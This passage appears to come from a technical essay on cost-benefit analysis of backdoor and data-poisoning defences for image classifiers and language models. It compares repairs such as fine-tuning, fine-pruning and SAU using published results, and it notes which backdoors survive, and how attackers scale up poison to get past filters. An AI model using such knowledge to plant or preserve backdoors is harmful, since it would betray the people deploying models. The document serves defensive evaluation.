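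Practitioners who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders had no access to their data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, partly supports them, reporting that access to training data is often restricted and that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter impractically large shares of it. But Souly and colleagues' experiments show that a tiny share can be enough, and the saboteurs in the reported incident had legitimate access. A company should therefore ask how many examples its least trusted contributor could alter.

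Nobody can measure p precisely, but the company can calculate the value of p at which its choice would change. It then only has to judge whether p is above or below that value.

### Expected loss of accuracy

A defence has two accuracy costs. The reported cost, which most papers give, is the accuracy a poisoned model loses when the defender applies the defence. The clean-model cost is what a clean twin loses. If the model is poisoned with probability p, the expected loss is

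$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{reported}}$$

Xu and colleagues measured the loss in generalisation and the compute used when defending against the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10, with 11 random seeds. All the defences in this table except ABL repair a trained model. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean images barely activate and then fine-tunes the rest, ANP masks suspect neurons, and SAU is an unlearning method.

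| Defence | Clean-model cost (points) | Reported cost (points) | Expected loss at p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| NAD (distillation) | 0.33 | 2.10 | 0.42 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.05 | −0.22 | 0.99 |
| SAU | 2.70 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| ANP | 2.49 | 6.50 | 2.69 |
| I-BAU | 5.70 | 3.85 | 5.61 |
| ABL | 33.2 | 9.4 | 32.0 |

When p, the chance of poisoning, is 5%, the loss on a clean model has 95% of the weight in the expected loss. NAD's expected loss is then less than a sixth of SAU's, even though its reported loss is higher, at 2.10 points against 1.39. SAU has a lower expected loss than NAD only if p exceeds 77%. Fine-pruning has a lower expected loss than NAD once p exceeds 24%.

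Xu and colleagues found four such reversals on BadNets, but they looked for them only after a preregistered test had failed. None held up statistically on two other attacks, WaNet and Blended. The formula is arithmetic and applies to any defence, but these crossover points may not hold for a company's own models.

### Counting the attacks that survive

Judging defences only by expected accuracy loss favours those that do very little, so the calculation also has to include the harm from backdoors they leave in place. BadNets is a poor test of removal because it is easy to remove. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each removed it in all 11 runs. A backdoor counted as removed if the attack success rate was at most 5% and the model still worked. On four other attacks, including Blended and Refool (which adds a reflection to the image), Xu and colleagues found that the same three repairs removed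 the backdoor in only 1 of 69 runs. SAU removed it in at least half the runs on three of those four attacks.

To compare these results, the company has to put accuracy and harm in the same units. Let v be the value of one percentage point of accuracy, K the price of the extra computation, s the probability that the backdoor survives the defence, and H the harm it then does:

$$\text{expected loss}=v\big[(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{reported}}\big]+K+p\,s\,H$$

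Suppose a point of accuracy is worth €10,000, p is 0.05 and computation is cheap enough to ignore. Against Blended, fine-tuning removed none of the backdoors, so s is 1. SAU may have removed more than half of them, but we take its s as 0.5 here. The accuracy losses also change slightly. Under Blended, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 0.20 points on clean models and 0.62 on poisoned ones, while SAU lowers it by 3.06 and 4.12.

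| Defence | BadNets, harm of €5 million | Blended, harm of €100,000 | Blended, harm of €5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €250,000 | €5,000 | €250,000 |
| Fine-tuning | €1,740 | €7,210 | €252,210 |
| SAU | €26,345 | €33,630 | €156,130 |

Fine-tuning is by far the best choice against BadNets, but it is never the best option against Blended, because it loses a little accuracy without removing any of the backdoor. If the harm from a Blended attack is €5 million, SAU saves the company about €96,000 compared with fine-tuning, even though it loses 14 times as much accuracy. If the harm is only €100,000, the company does best with no defence.

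The same numbers give the break-even chance of poison, p. Against Blended, SAU is better than no defence once p exceeds about 1.2% if the harm is €5 million, or 78% if the harm is €100,000. In either case the company can decide without knowing whether p is 3% or 8%.

The company doesn't know which attack it faces. Giving the most weight to the attack that each candidate handles worst is safer than averaging over a plausible mix, because an attacker who knows that the company relies on fine-tuning would use Blended.

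### Does a larger accuracy loss buy more security?

Many evaluations limit how much accuracy a defence may lose. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, stopped any defence that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%. They gave the defences about 12,800 trusted images, or 1% of the clean data. Their attack can make a classifier assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The triggers for similar classes share features, so poisoned samples aimed at one class also help the attack on others.

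| Defence | Attack success, 2,000 poisoned images | Attack success, 8,000 poisoned images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.1% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5% | 95.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| NAD | 73.9% | 95.3% |

(Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it.)

Under this limit the defences barely weakened the attack, partly because the limit itself restricted them. To stay within it, Schneider and colleagues had to reduce fine-pruning to 0.1% of the layer they pruned, which leaves the network almost untouched. When they relaxed the limit for fine-tuning, attack success fell roughly in a straight line as the permitted accuracy loss grew. They add that this doesn't apply to every defence, since Neural Cleanse hardly reduces accuracy. Removing the limit altogether is also risky, as NAD's collapse in the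 ImageNet tests by Abad and colleagues showed.

Later measurements on CIFAR-10, a smaller data set, look more like a threshold than a straight line. Xu and colleagues tested two repairs at several strengths against the BadNets attack, using eight separately poisoned models. They averaged the accuracy losses over only the successful runs.

| Setting | Accuracy lost (points) | Backdoors removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
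| Fine-pruning, 10% of channels | 0.57 | 3 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% | 1.12 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 2.08 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 3.43 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1.17 | 2 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.28 | 8 of 8 |

Pruning 20% of the channels instead of 10% lost about half a point more accuracy and removed every backdoor. Pruning 40% also removed them all but tripled the accuracy loss. A practitioner who can accept a loss of at most two points could use fine-pruning at its best setting, but could use fine-tuning only at a learning rate that usually fails to remove the backdoor.

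A 7-billion-parameter language model had to lose more accuracy before the defence worked. Xu and colleagues gave it further training on clean instructions in 17 different ways and measured how much accuracy it lost on MMLU. The six mildest versions lost between 2.9 and 4.4 points and left attack success rates of 44% to 96%. The versions that worked lost between 5.4 and 11.9 points, and at both ends of that range the attack failed on all 100 triggered prompts. A two-point limit on accuracy loss would have ruled out every version that worked. The experiment was exploratory and tested one poisoned model, so the threshold could differ for another model.

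A limit on accuracy loss can also make a defence less effective. When Xu and colleagues limited ANP to a two-point loss of accuracy on trusted images, it removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. When they forced it to prune 20% of neurons, it removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 models but lost 7.7 points of accuracy and ruined two of the models, so neither setting would suit most companies.

Accuracy loss is a poor guide to which defence is more secure. On the four attacks that fine-tuning couldn't remove, I-BAU reduced the accuracy of clean twins by 5 to 6 points and SAU by 3 to 4. Yet I-BAU removed the backdoor in at least half its runs on only one of the four attacks, while SAU did so on three. Abad and colleagues found a similar problem with Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct. Metasift and AIBD had two of the lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-100,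 but they got there by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace kept accuracy at about 53%, with an attack success rate of about 22%.

All of these trade-offs can look better than they are if the attacker doesn't adapt, as Borgnia and colleagues' tests of differentially private training showed. According to Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of defence papers consider an adaptive attacker. Xu and colleagues didn't test one, but they suggest that an attacker might shape the poison to change the same weights as useful abilities do, so that removal would reduce accuracy more.

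An attacker can also respond by sending more poison. If a filter removes a share f of poisoned documents at random, the attacker needs to submit 1/(1 − f) times as many to get the same number through. Xu and colleagues calculate that an attack that needs 250 documents would need 2,500 against a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 against one that catches 99%. They consider neither number a barrier on the open web. Either could be a barrier for a supplier who provides only 2,000 photographs in total, which is another reason to start by identifying who can poison which data.

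### How trusted clean data changes the bill

The accuracy lost to a repair also depends on how much trusted clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues varied that amount on CIFAR-10. The accuracy losses in this table come from models without a backdoor, and the removal counts come from poisoned models. A few runs didn't finish.

| Trusted images | Fine-pruning: points lost | Backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost | Backdoors removed |
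| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (1%) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor even with 500 clean images, and adding more mainly reduced the accuracy it lost. Fine-tuning with 500 images lost little accuracy but removed no backdoors, and it became dependable only with far more clean data than most defenders have. Two papers could therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same method only because one used 500 clean images and the other used 10,000.

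Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller accuracy loss with larger data sets mainly to the number of updates, because more data gives more updates in the same number of epochs. Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether a defender with few images could compensate by training for longer. With 5% of the data, training for 100 epochs instead of ten reduced the average accuracy loss on clean models only from 2.49 to 2.24 points across six fine-tuning and fine-pruning settings. The longer runs also used a lower learning rate for fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

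The company can estimate the cost and value of clean data. At ten seconds per image, checking 500 photographs takes about an hour and a half, and checking 10,000 takes about 28 hours. On the figures in the table, the extra checking would reduce fine-pruning's accuracy loss by 2.6 points, worth about €26,000 in the earlier example. But Zeng and colleagues found that checking by eye misses most poisoned images with correct labels, so the company might need to take new photographs itself, which costs more. The last row of the table has little practical use because a company with 50,000 trusted images could train on those alone and wouldn't need to repair anything.

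Removing some backdoors takes much more clean data. Schneider and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean ImageNet data, or some 512,000 images, to remove the universal backdoor completely within the 2% limit. Checking those images at ten seconds each would take over 1,400 hours.

It isn't clear that more data helps a language model in the same way. When Xu and colleagues varied the clean set from 250 to 4,000 examples for one 7-billion-parameter model, the loss on the clean twin ranged from 7.5 to 14.4 points with no trend. Training was unstable in some of these runs, and the comparison used only one pair of models.

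### Testing candidates within a budget

Testing defences can be cheap for small models. Xu and colleagues' main comparison, which covered seven attacks and eight defences on CIFAR-10, took 118 GPU hours. At €3 an hour that is €354, far less than the value of one point of accuracy in the example. The same tests on a large language model could cost more than fine-tuning the model, so a company would want to rule out poor defences early.

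A short trial can reveal a disaster. Xu and colleagues applied one fine-tuning defence to three language models and measured MMLU after 40 and 120 steps:

| Model | Points lost after 40 steps | After 120 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 33.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 | 5.8 |

A 40-step trial was enough to show that this defence would ruin Mistral. It was much less useful for predicting the final loss of the other two models, since Llama's loss more than doubled after those 40 steps.

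The company can't build an exact clean twin of its own model because it doesn't know which examples are poisoned, but it can use a separately trained clean model with the same design and recipe. Xu and colleagues found that this substitute was off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The error was between 1.6 and 6.8 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, because their results vary widely from run to run. A company considering one of these four would have to average several clean runs.

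Attack success also needs repeated tests. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on the same CIFAR-100 task. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half, so one successful test is weak evidence that a defence will work on the company's final model. Abad and colleagues also recommend tuning every candidate with the same effort, because a carefully tuned defence will usually beat one left on its default settings.

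After these tests, the company discards the candidates that exceed its limits and compares the expected losses of the rest. If none has a lower expected loss than using no defence, the company can still reduce the risk in other ways. For instance, dropping two of the three suppliers would lower p from 4.9% to 3.0% without any change to training.

A practitioner can also keep the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues moved a poisoned language model's weights a small distance back towards such a checkpoint. Attack success fell from 98% to 10%, and MMLU rose from 71.9% to 72.4%. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model kept what it had learned in fine-tuning, and the method won't remove a backdoor that the earlier checkpoint already contains.

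### What do practitioners do?

Vassilev explained in a presentation that an organisation can't maximise accuracy and robustness to attack at the same time, and must set its priorities according to the system and its use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the report as voluntary guidance. The report also identifies significant problems with current mitigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

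There is much less evidence of what organisations do. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which shares its main title with the NIST report. The interviewees feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning, but only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with such attacks. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and malware and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". Another interviewee used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

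Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an attack, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. But the measures they counted were general ones, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Their figures don't show how many organisations use backdoor defences, during training or otherwise, or how much accuracy those organisations would give up for one. The 2% limit comes from researchers' experiments, so it isn't evidence of what companies accept.

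These surveys were also done before many companies began fine-tuning large language models. A newer one, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), includes people from several companies, but its authors warn that the sample is too small to represent the industry.
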